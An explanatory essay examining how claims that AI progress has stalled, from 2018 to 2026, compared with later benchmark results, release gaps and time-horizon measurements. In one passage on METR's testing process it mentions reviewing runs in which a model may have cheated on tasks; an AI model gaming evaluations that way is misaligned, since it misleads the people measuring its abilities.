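# How forecasters misread quiet periods in AI progress

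## What outsiders can see of AI progress

A stall call is a public statement that progress in artificial intelligence has stopped, has slowed sharply or is about to. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for *The New Yorker*, made one in his essay "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" on August 12, 2025, five days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-5. GPT-5 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person around two hours and 17 minutes, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the rival company Anthropic released early in February 2026. The estimate was rough, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low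 end was more than double GPT-5's figure.

Since at least 2018, observers have claimed that AI progress was stalling, in some cases shortly before a large advance. They tend to do so in a quiet period, a stretch of weeks or months in which the public sees no clear advance in what AI can do. A few companies build the strongest systems, or frontier models, and decide when anyone else may use them. Outsiders can follow only the visible frontier, the level of the best model they can use or test, which can stay the same while work inside the companies advances.

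### From training to outside tests

Training a language model starts with pretraining, the broadest stage. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely. The resulting model predicts text fluently and contains a great deal of knowledge, but it has no particular tendency to work through problems.

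Later stages of training, above all reinforcement learning, supply that habit. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. A reasoning model is a language model that has had enough of this training to work at length on a problem before answering. The method suits tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, says it has driven gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. So a programmer and an editor can honestly disagree about the same six months, because the programmer has seen far more improvement.

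While a model is being trained, the public learns almost nothing about it beyond rumour. The company's staff then start using it, but outsiders can't, apart from occasional researchers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk study, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. In November, METR followed with a closer look at one company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

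Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in that study, summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She writes that capabilities at Anthropic, as measured by an internal index of test results, grew about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as over the previous twelve months. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives a different baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, and puts the speed-up at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Readers cannot easily check the reasoning behind either version. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The speed-up had therefore been running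 for a year when the public learned of it, and the published conclusion had wide error bars.

A company tests its model before release, sometimes with outside help, and the results mostly stay private until launch. METR publishes its estimates once a model is public. Its log lists GPT-5 under August 6, 2025, a day before the release date recorded by the research group Epoch AI. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so METR must have started measuring GPT-5 before its release.

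When a company releases a model, outsiders get the model itself and the scores the company reports, which it may have chosen to make the model look good. Epoch AI acknowledges that risk and tries to offset it by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

Independent measurement usually comes last, and its timing is erratic. METR tries a new model on a small set of tasks to find suitable software tools for it, then launches about 1,000 runs, six per task. In theory these finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated. Comparing METR's log with Epoch's release dates gives a delay of one day for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25 days for Claude Opus 4.5, 55 for GPT-5.2 and 77 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had the top score in Epoch's table at the end of 2025. Some models get no number. In May 2026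 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Benchmarks, the ECI and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A result like that is informative because it sits in the middle of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that models of very different ability can all score 0% on a test that is too hard for them, or 100% on one that is too easy. Models now pass through the middle of the scale so fast that no single benchmark can show whether progress over several years is speeding up or slowing down. Once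 the leading models all score near the ceiling, which researchers call saturation, a flat line reflects the limits of the test more than the abilities of the models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, using a statistical model that estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. More recently, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, a difference that the overall score hides. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from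 Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's employee standard, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index.

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to that time, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%, or sometimes 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's time, and the model is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is near the limit of what the older tasks could measure, since METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continues that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". By then METR had added much longer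 and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

The growth rate of time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

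Even the growth rate can be misread. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Progress will appear fast while models move through the two-to-30-minute range and slower once they pass it, even if the underlying pace stays the same.

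The sharpest objection comes from data on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based time horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. The benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Those figures were converted from ECI scores, not measured directly by METR, and METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real labour, so a large gap in level is not very surprising. Naam also found, more relevantly for stall calls, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company is thin evidence, but it does cover the rate of growth, which most stall calls have no evidence about.

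### Three claims that sound alike

"AI has stalled" can mean that nobody has seen an advance lately, that capability is growing more slowly than it did, or that capability has stopped growing. Writers switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph. Whether anyone has seen an advance depends on what has reached the public. Slower growth and no growth are claims about the models themselves, including those the public cannot see, so they need other evidence. A slowdown should appear as a breakpoint, a date at which the slope of a trend changes, and a full stop should appear as a flat line on tests where higher scores are still possible.

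The autumn of 2025 is a useful case because the ECI covers it closely. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on its release on August 7. Over the next fourteen weeks, the best score in Epoch AI's table rose only to 150.3, a change far smaller than the error in the estimates. Anyone watching the top score could have correctly said that no advance had appeared. Then on November 18, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0. Over the whole 103 days, the top score rose at about 14 points a year, compared with about 17 between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro's score has a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so the two rates are too close to tell apart.

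Companies release models at intervals, so even steady progress behind the scenes looks from outside like a series of jumps with flat stretches between them. Outsiders would see a flat stretch if progress had stopped, but they would also see one most of the time if it had continued, so a flat stretch is weak evidence that progress has stopped. It becomes stronger evidence when it lasts much longer than the usual gap between releases, the tests still leave room for higher scores, and there is some reason to think that the companies are not holding back anything better.

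AI progress can speed up even in a year without a very large jump. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been no such jump that year, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by then. Progress fell short of that, but by his estimate the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days in 2024 and the historical 210.

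People can also mistake a release for a sign of recent progress. When a company launches a model it has held for months, the public sees an advance, whether or not the company's research has progressed in the meantime.

### How to judge a stall call

A fair way to test a claim that AI progress has stalled is to compare exactly what the forecaster claimed, and the evidence for it, with what the same measures showed 6 to 18 months later. Six months is usually enough time for another model to be released and for outside testers to evaluate it. The 18-month limit is fair to the forecaster, because some advance nearly always comes eventually, and a breakthrough five years later does not refute a claim about this year's pace. Using the same measures prevents either side from changing the standard afterwards, though a saturated benchmark has to be replaced with a harder one of the same kind. If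 the forecaster claimed only that growth had slowed, better models do not settle the question, and the test has to compare rates of growth.

Whether Newport's essay was wrong depends on the first of these questions. METR's figures contradicted it within six months if it meant that language models had nearly stopped improving, but not if it meant that GPT-5 was a smaller step than its predecessors, since the scores of later models don't affect the size of that step.

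Claims with numbers are much easier to judge. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. By March 5, after Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Claims that progress has stalled seldom name a measure or a date, so anyone judging one often has to decide first which measure its author would have accepted.

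## Stall calls from 2018 to 2022 and what followed

### Warnings of an AI winter

Many of the stall calls of 2018 to 2020 were forecasts of an "AI winter", a collapse in the field's funding and reputation like those of the 1970s and 1980s. Although an AI winter is defined by funding and reputation, the forecasters mostly argued from the state of the technology, so it is fair to check their evidence against how the technology later developed.

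*AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018), the best-known warning, was a blog post by the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski, published on May 28, 2018, that drew nearly a quarter of a million views within five months. It began with the mood among the leaders of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Andrew Ng, one of its most prominent promoters, had tweeted 0.8 times a day in 2016 but only 0.26 times a day in the first months of 2018. Google's laboratory DeepMind had shown nothing "breathtaking" since its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. On ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test, networks with 100 times the computing power of the 2012 model AlexNet had more or less stopped improving. Worst of all, self-driving cars were failing in public, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

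Piekniewski set no date for the AI winter he predicted. He compared it to a stock market crash, almost certain to come but impossible to time, and guessed "perhaps sooner rather than later". Nine days later, in *AI winter addendum*, he explained that he had said only that the hype was cracking, not that it was fading, which made the forecast even harder to check.

He was largely right about the cars. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, published later in 2018, listed the carmakers' promises of full autonomy (Tesla by 2018, General Motors by 2019, Ford by 2021) and called them increasingly misguided. His argument was weaker when he extended it from cars to deep learning in general. A car that handles 99% of situations still needs its driver, so the technology can improve for years without becoming a product, whereas a language model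 that is right most of the time is already useful to someone who can check its work.

His argument about ImageNet was more serious. He wrote that extra computing power helped little without far more data, and that in practice only simulated games could supply that much. This was reasonable for photographs, which people have to label one by one, but wrong for text, because a model can pretrain by predicting the next word, which needs no labels, and the internet holds trillions of words. OpenAI published its first GPT model two weeks after Piekniewski's post, and Google published BERT, another model trained on unlabelled text, that October. Piekniewski mentioned neither in the update he posted on October 29. He wrote at length about Tesla, Waymo and Uber, quoted a tweet in which the software developer François Chollet called the rate of progress "the slowest in 5 years", and noted that the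 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* remained unsolved the last time he had checked. Three days later he added a correction, because OpenAI had solved it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject.

Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, worried about cost. In a July 2019 talk, reported in VentureBeat's *Facebook VP: AI has a compute dependency problem*, he said that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most computing power they could afford for one experiment. He still saw gains from adding more, but said the tenfold yearly growth since 2012 was "just not possible" to sustain. The report mentions GPT-2 once, as an example of the carbon emissions of training. By the end of the year Pesenti was blunter. *Wired* quoted him as expecting to hit the wall at some point and adding, "In many ways we already have."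 Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* reproduced the passage that December.

Pesenti's arithmetic was correct, since a bill that grows tenfold a year is 10,000 times larger after four years. But he treated the budget as roughly fixed, when it depended on what the buyers expected to get for their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI eleven days after VentureBeat's report, and ten months later OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Professional forecasters later made the same mistake with less excuse. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, both AI experts and generalists with strong records in a 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and it cost more than $100 million, according to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

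By early 2020 the doubts had reached the general press. In the BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?*, published that January, Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI in Edinburgh, described "a general feeling of plateau", and the roboticist Noel Sharkey preferred the term "AI autumn". Neil Lawrence of Cambridge disagreed and thought the industry was still in its "wonder years". In June, Cross wrote in *The Economist* (*An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*) that a full winter was unlikely but that researchers were starting to wonder whether the technology had hit a wall. He also made the only claim in this group specifically about language, writing that chatbots and similar systems produced "a shallow appearance of understanding", which would limit how useful they could become. Whether such systems understand language is still disputed,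 but his prediction about their usefulness now looks wrong.

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020, so the advance was already public when Cross's article appeared. Specialists had missed it too. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern recalls "much scoffing" at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks, and says the consensus was disappointment. Opinion changed over the next six months, once people could try the model and share its writing. On November 30, 2020, ten months after Rieser spoke of a plateau, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes with near-laboratory accuracy.

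### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In September 2021 *Fortune* published Vanian's *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter* (2021). By the start of 2022, many people were talking about an AI winter again, according to Loukides's *Digesting 2022* (2023). On March 10 that year, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur who had criticised neural networks since the 1990s, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) in the magazine *Nautilus*.

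The title is stronger than the text, in which Marcus wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". OpenAI had found in 2020 that language models improved in a regular way as they grew and were trained on more data, a pattern known as the scaling laws. Marcus replied that the models were improving at predicting words, which is not comprehension, and that the laws were observations that might stop holding. He cited DeepMind's finding that models larger than GPT-3 gained less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense than on other things, and a Google paper whose larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. He also described how GPT-3, told that a thirsty person had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

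His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules of ordinary programming. A program that computes x = y + 2 gets it right for every y, including values unlike any it has processed before, whereas a neural network tends to do best on inputs similar to its training examples. As evidence, he pointed to a 2021 contest to play *NetHack*, a game that builds a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one. He counted AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as hybrids.

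The next year went like this:

| Date | Days after the essay | System | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 4, 2022 | 25 | PaLM (Google) | Explained newly written jokes, among other language tasks |
| April 6, 2022 | 27 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Made detailed images from written descriptions |
| June 30, 2022 | 112 | Minerva (Google) | Solved 50.3% of MATH, a set of school contest problems; the previous best was about 7% |
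| November 30, 2022 | 265 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Put a capable chatbot in front of the general public |
| March 14, 2023 | 369 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; GPT-3 had scored 44% |

Like Marcus, many others failed to see this coming. Planned Obsolescence describes a mid-2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, conducted after the first three systems were public. The respondents expected it to take years for AI to be able to write an essay for a high-school history class, but it took a few months.

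One problem was that Marcus's evidence came from GPT-3 and closely related models, and the juice example dated from 2020. The finding about reasoning was real, but the tests behind it mostly required models to answer immediately. In January 2022 researchers at Google had shown that large models did much better at such problems if they first wrote out their steps. Some of the weakness that had looked like a limit of scale came from how people prompted the models.

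### Marcus's defence

Early in 2025 Marcus argued that events had proved him right, and he had a better case than his critics allowed. Two months after the essay, the DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas had written, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) treats this as the position he was attacking, that more data and computing power would by themselves lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. By late 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen had said that models were hitting the same ceiling, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pointed out that scaling laws were not physical laws.

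The companies had meanwhile turned to reasoning models. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus argued that those months and what followed them had vindicated him. He counted the turn to reasoning models as evidence, since he had said the field would need new techniques. He also claimed two successes for the hybrid approach. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used explicit rules to check answers while training its reasoning model R1, and AlphaFold had won its makers a Nobel Prize. The old errors also persisted. Grok 3, which xAI had trained with 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, gave him a report of an earthquake in Montana that never happened. He conceded that he had not foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, would work.

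In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus called an older argument the essay's central motivation. He explained it to Hoffmann in the interview *Not on the Best Path*. In 1998 he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. The networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen but failed systematically on odd ones. He argued that today's models have the same weakness on a larger scale and break down when a problem is far enough from their training data.

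Even if that is true, it does not show how fast AI will improve, because companies keep adding training data, which widens the range of cases that are familiar to the system. A system with a permanent weakness can still get much better every year. The essay conflated a claim about what deep learning could never do alone with a claim about what was happening to it in 2022, and one has held up better than the other.

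The long-run claim has held up. No company reached AGI by pretraining alone, and the leading ones added other methods, especially reinforcement learning, so de Freitas's side was wrong on that point. The claim about diminishing returns failed, even allowing for "perhaps", because large gains in reasoning and general knowledge arrived within about a year. Marcus now says the period included one more huge advance and that he had been agnostic about how many were left. But if an unstated number of huge advances could come before the wall, predicting a wall doesn't help forecast the next year.

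Reliability is harder to judge. Models still invented facts in 2025, so scale had not cured the problem. The Google paper he cited made the further point that scale had failed to reduce it, and testing that would require error rates over time. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), Marcus allowed that there is "an argument that things are improving" and based most of his argument on the industry's finances.

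"Genuine comprehension" came without a test, so nobody can score it. The call for hybrids is very hard to prove wrong, because the essay's definition of symbol manipulation covers any neural network attached to conventional software. In a post on X in May 2026, Marcus counted Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as a hybrid, since it runs code and works inside ordinary software. That fits the definition, and programs that write and run code have become a large part of AI. But his opponents mean something else when they reject hybrids. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning quoted by Scientific American, still thinks that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Minerva fits neither side's position. Google trained PaLM further on mathematical text and had it write out its steps, which is more than bare scaling, but it used no calculator or symbolic engine.

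Marcus has since made one prediction that comes closer to giving a date. In July 2024, he wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI would "soon flame out". More than two years later, he wrote in a November 2026 post that things were "starting to fall apart".

### The MATH contest

Forecasters with prize money at stake made a similar mistake. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

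One of the four was MATH, which Steinhardt's own group had built from contest problems for strong high-school students. Computer science students who tried it scored between 40% and 90%, while the best model scored about 7%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and, according to Planned Obsolescence, thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57% and the best model reached 67.5%, which also fell outside their 90% range. Their forecast for recognising actions in video was only slightly low. They were too optimistic about image recognition under deliberate attack, predicting 70.4% when the actual score was 66.6%.

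Nobody in the contest predicted a stall. The median forecast was that accuracy on MATH would pass 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast at the time. But like the essayists, the forecasters tended to judge how hard the problem was from the latest results. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had encouraged this by reporting that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. Yet in 2021 hardly anyone had tried to build a model for these problems, so the low scores didn't show much about how hard they were.

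Hypermind's software may have added to the error by limiting how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. That limit can't be the whole explanation, because Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a forecast without it, and they put 50% at around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

The size of the miss was partly due to luck. Google published Minerva on June 30, 2022, the day the first questions closed, with a result that the forecasters had not expected for another three years. If the questions had closed a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic about AI.

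After that shock, some people did much better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the following year's best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had published in July 2022. The crowd on the public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Others were slower to adjust. Generalist forecasters in the separate 2022 tournament at first gave MATH only a 5% chance of passing 55% by 2024, apparently because they had not heard about Minerva. The Hypermind forecasters guessed too low on MMLU for the second year in a row. Their median was 72.5% in the summer of 2022, and GPT-4 eventually scored 86.4%. One participant did not forecast on that question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

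## Long gaps between models: the year after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, 1,020 days after it presented GPT-3. The gap between GPT-1 and GPT-2 had been 248 days, and the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had been 469, so each wait was about twice as long as the one before. GPT-5 came in August 2025, 877 days after GPT-4. If the waits had kept doubling, it would have arrived in the autumn of 2028.

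The waits between models grew largely because each jump was so large. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4 took about 68 times as much computation as training GPT-3. For a jump like that, a company has to obtain and connect the chips, gather the data and settle the main design, and the training run then takes months. Most of what the researchers learn in the meantime can only be used in the next model. Testing adds more time, several months in GPT-4's case. A company can therefore make progress every week but release only one flagship model a year.

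Suppose a company's methods improve by one point a month on some scale, and it releases a model every 12 months. Outsiders see no progress for a year and then a jump of 12 points. If they measure progress in the eleventh month, they will find none, and if they compare the week before the release with the week after, they will find a year's progress in two weeks. They can get the correct rate of one point a month only by comparing one release with the next. If four equally good companies each released one model a year at evenly spaced times, the public would instead see a gain of three points every three months.

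The release gap is the time between one model taking the public lead and the next. It depends on how fast companies improve and also on how many are near the front, and for most of 2023 OpenAI was the only one.

### The plateau of 2023

GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and several models released later in 2023 score lower. Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, both from July, score 119.4 and 113.2. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, from December, scores 116.7. Google announced a larger model, Gemini Ultra, at the same time and reported better results than GPT-4's on most benchmarks, but the public could not use it until February 2024. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores 121.7, below the original, although the error ranges overlap.

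OpenAI did improve its product during the year. In November 2023 it announced GPT-4 Turbo, which could take in much longer documents than GPT-4 and cost less to use. Neither change counts towards a score of this kind. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out speed and price, so the score can stay flat in a year when the same ability becomes much cheaper.

People began talking about limits within weeks of GPT-4's release. In April 2023, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the era of ever larger models was ending, though he expected OpenAI to improve its models in other ways. That October, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the best-known claim that progress had stalled, in an interview with the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*. "We have reached a plateau," he said of OpenAI's GPT models, and the next version "will not be much better" (translation from BizPac Review,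 2023). Das (2023) reported the interview on October 26 in *ChatGPT, Generative AI have peaked, OpenAI's GPT-5 won't be much better*. In April 2024, Gary Marcus argued that language models were reaching a point of diminishing returns.

Gates's prediction was more cautious than the headlines about it. According to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*, he admitted that he could be wrong and that many good people at OpenAI, including Altman, disagreed with him. He also expected the existing technology to become cheaper and more reliable within two to five years. He had underestimated these models before. In February 2023 he told *Forbes* that he had doubted that systems without explicit symbolic logic would scale, until OpenAI persuaded him.

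Gates still looked right six months after the interview. The best public model in late April 2024, a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), less than two points above GPT-4. After twelve months the best score was 136.6, from OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini. After eighteen months it was 147.1, from o3, which was 21 points above GPT-4. Epoch AI has said that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched, so 21 points would be about four doublings. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4.

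He has a better case if he meant only the original GPT recipe, in which each model is a larger version of the last and answers without lengthy reasoning. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024 the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, while the best non-reasoning models have risen by only six. That is slower growth, but hardly a plateau. And people who heard that generative AI had reached a ceiling would not have expected OpenAI to release a model as strong as o1 fourteen months later.

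Gates and Marcus lacked the most important evidence, results from a model trained with far more computation than GPT-4, because nobody had released one yet. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Claude 2 used about a fifth of GPT-4's training computation and the largest Llama 2 about a twenty-sixth. The first models with more than ten times GPT-4's computation, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, did not appear until February 2025. They scored 13 and 12 points above GPT-4, partly because of better data and methods. In 2023 most of the industry was still trying to reach GPT-4's scale, so a year of flat results was very weak evidence of what would happen beyond it.

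### How far ahead of its time GPT-4 was

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, report scores on a smaller scale, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. GPT-4 scores 1.60. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released about a year later, was the first model to pass it, with 1.67. The top score rose by 0.07 in that first year and by 0.61 in the next nine and a half months, reaching 2.28 with o1 in December 2024.

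Their formula for converting scores into time horizons gives about four minutes for GPT-4, five for Claude 3 Opus and 46 for o1. Part of the jump from five to 46 minutes is an effect of the measure. Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI in the range between two and 30 minutes, and the jump crosses most of that range.

The frontier rose by 0.352 a year until April 2024, when the trend became steeper. At the earlier pace, it would have gained about 0.62 in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1. It actually gained slightly more, 0.68, although more than half of that time passed with almost no visible gain.

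That sum doesn't yet prove that GPT-4 was early. The same scores would fit a GPT-4 that arrived exactly on trend, followed by a real stall and then a real leap. To tell these apart, one has to estimate where the trend stood in March 2023. A simple way is to start from GPT-5's score of 2.65 in August 2025 and work backwards. Ho and colleagues fitted two versions of the trend, one with a change of slope in April 2024 (0.352 a year before and 0.689 after) and one with a constant slope of 0.55 a year. Running both back from GPT-5 gives these values:

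| Model | Date | Actual score | Trend with a change of slope | Trend with a constant slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 1.67 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 2.21 | 2.30 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

In both versions, GPT-4 was about a quarter of a unit above the trend when it came out, which is around eight months of progress at the older pace. Starting from o1 instead of GPT-5 would reduce that lead to about six months.

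If the slope changed in 2024, Claude 3 Opus was almost exactly on trend, and the trend catching up with GPT-4 explains nearly all of the quiet year. If the slope was constant, Claude 3 Opus was 0.19 below trend, so the catching up explains about 60% of the missing growth and the rest was a real lag that o1 then made up. Progress didn't stop for a year in either case, but a few slow months are possible if the slope was constant.

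This only checks for consistency, because the scores and the trend come from the same fit, and GPT-4 is one of the models that determine the slope. There are few good data from before GPT-4, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023, on which the earlier slope mostly rests, are very uncertain. An unusually strong model is also a bad starting point for measuring progress, because whatever follows it will tend to look slow. Nearly all observers in 2023 started from GPT-4, understandably, because it was the model everyone was using.

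Nobody had this trend line in October 2023, since Epoch AI built the index later. But Gates and others could have noticed that OpenAI's rivals were still well behind GPT-4 and that several were improving. A plateau would have been a more natural explanation if the whole field had been stuck at the same level despite several attempts to go beyond it.

### How long models stay in front

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from its release until February 29, 2024, the date Epoch AI gives for Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic released it publicly on March 4). The next longest lead in Epoch AI's count was o1's, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini with 96, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84 and GPT-5 with 61. Between Claude 3 Opus and June 2026, 17 models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. That count includes models that overtook another model from the same company.

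The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two interpretations of the record: GPT-4 was an outlier when it appeared, and competition has become much fiercer since. Both are probably right. Another outlier like GPT-4 could produce another long gap, even in a healthy field. But greater competition now makes a long gap less likely, because several companies would have to fall quiet at once.

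The count of 17 includes some very small steps. Epoch AI treats any increase in the estimated score as a change of lead, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. In June 2026 it announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, as ProPakistani reported. Epoch AI's later table puts GPT-5.5 Pro back in front, at 161.3 to 161.0. Neither model had changed, but scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data and recalculates them.

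It is unclear when GPT-4's lead ended, because its score is uncertain. Claude 3 Opus scores 126.9, only one point more than GPT-4, whose range runs from 121.4 to 133.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on June 20, 2024, scores 130.0 and is a better candidate for the first clear improvement. If the quiet period ended then, it lasted 464 days, or about fifteen months. People who saw little progress between the spring of 2023 and the summer of 2024 were therefore right about the best models released in that time, but wrong about what would follow.

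Longer gaps between releases don't necessarily mean slower progress. Between February 29 and June 20, 2024, the lead passed from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the top score rose only from 126.9 to 130.0, a rate of about ten points a year. The next three leaders came less than half as often, each after a gap of more than 80 days. Over those nine months, the top score rose at almost 20 points a year, reaching 144.9 when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

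Long gaps also take up more of the calendar than their number suggests. GPT-4's lead was one of 18, but it filled about 30% of the days between its release and mid-June 2026. A columnist writing about the state of AI on a random day in that period would therefore have had about a 30% chance of writing during that gap. Many commentators write about a plateau because nothing has come out for a while, so claims that progress has stalled are even more likely to fall in an unusually long gap.

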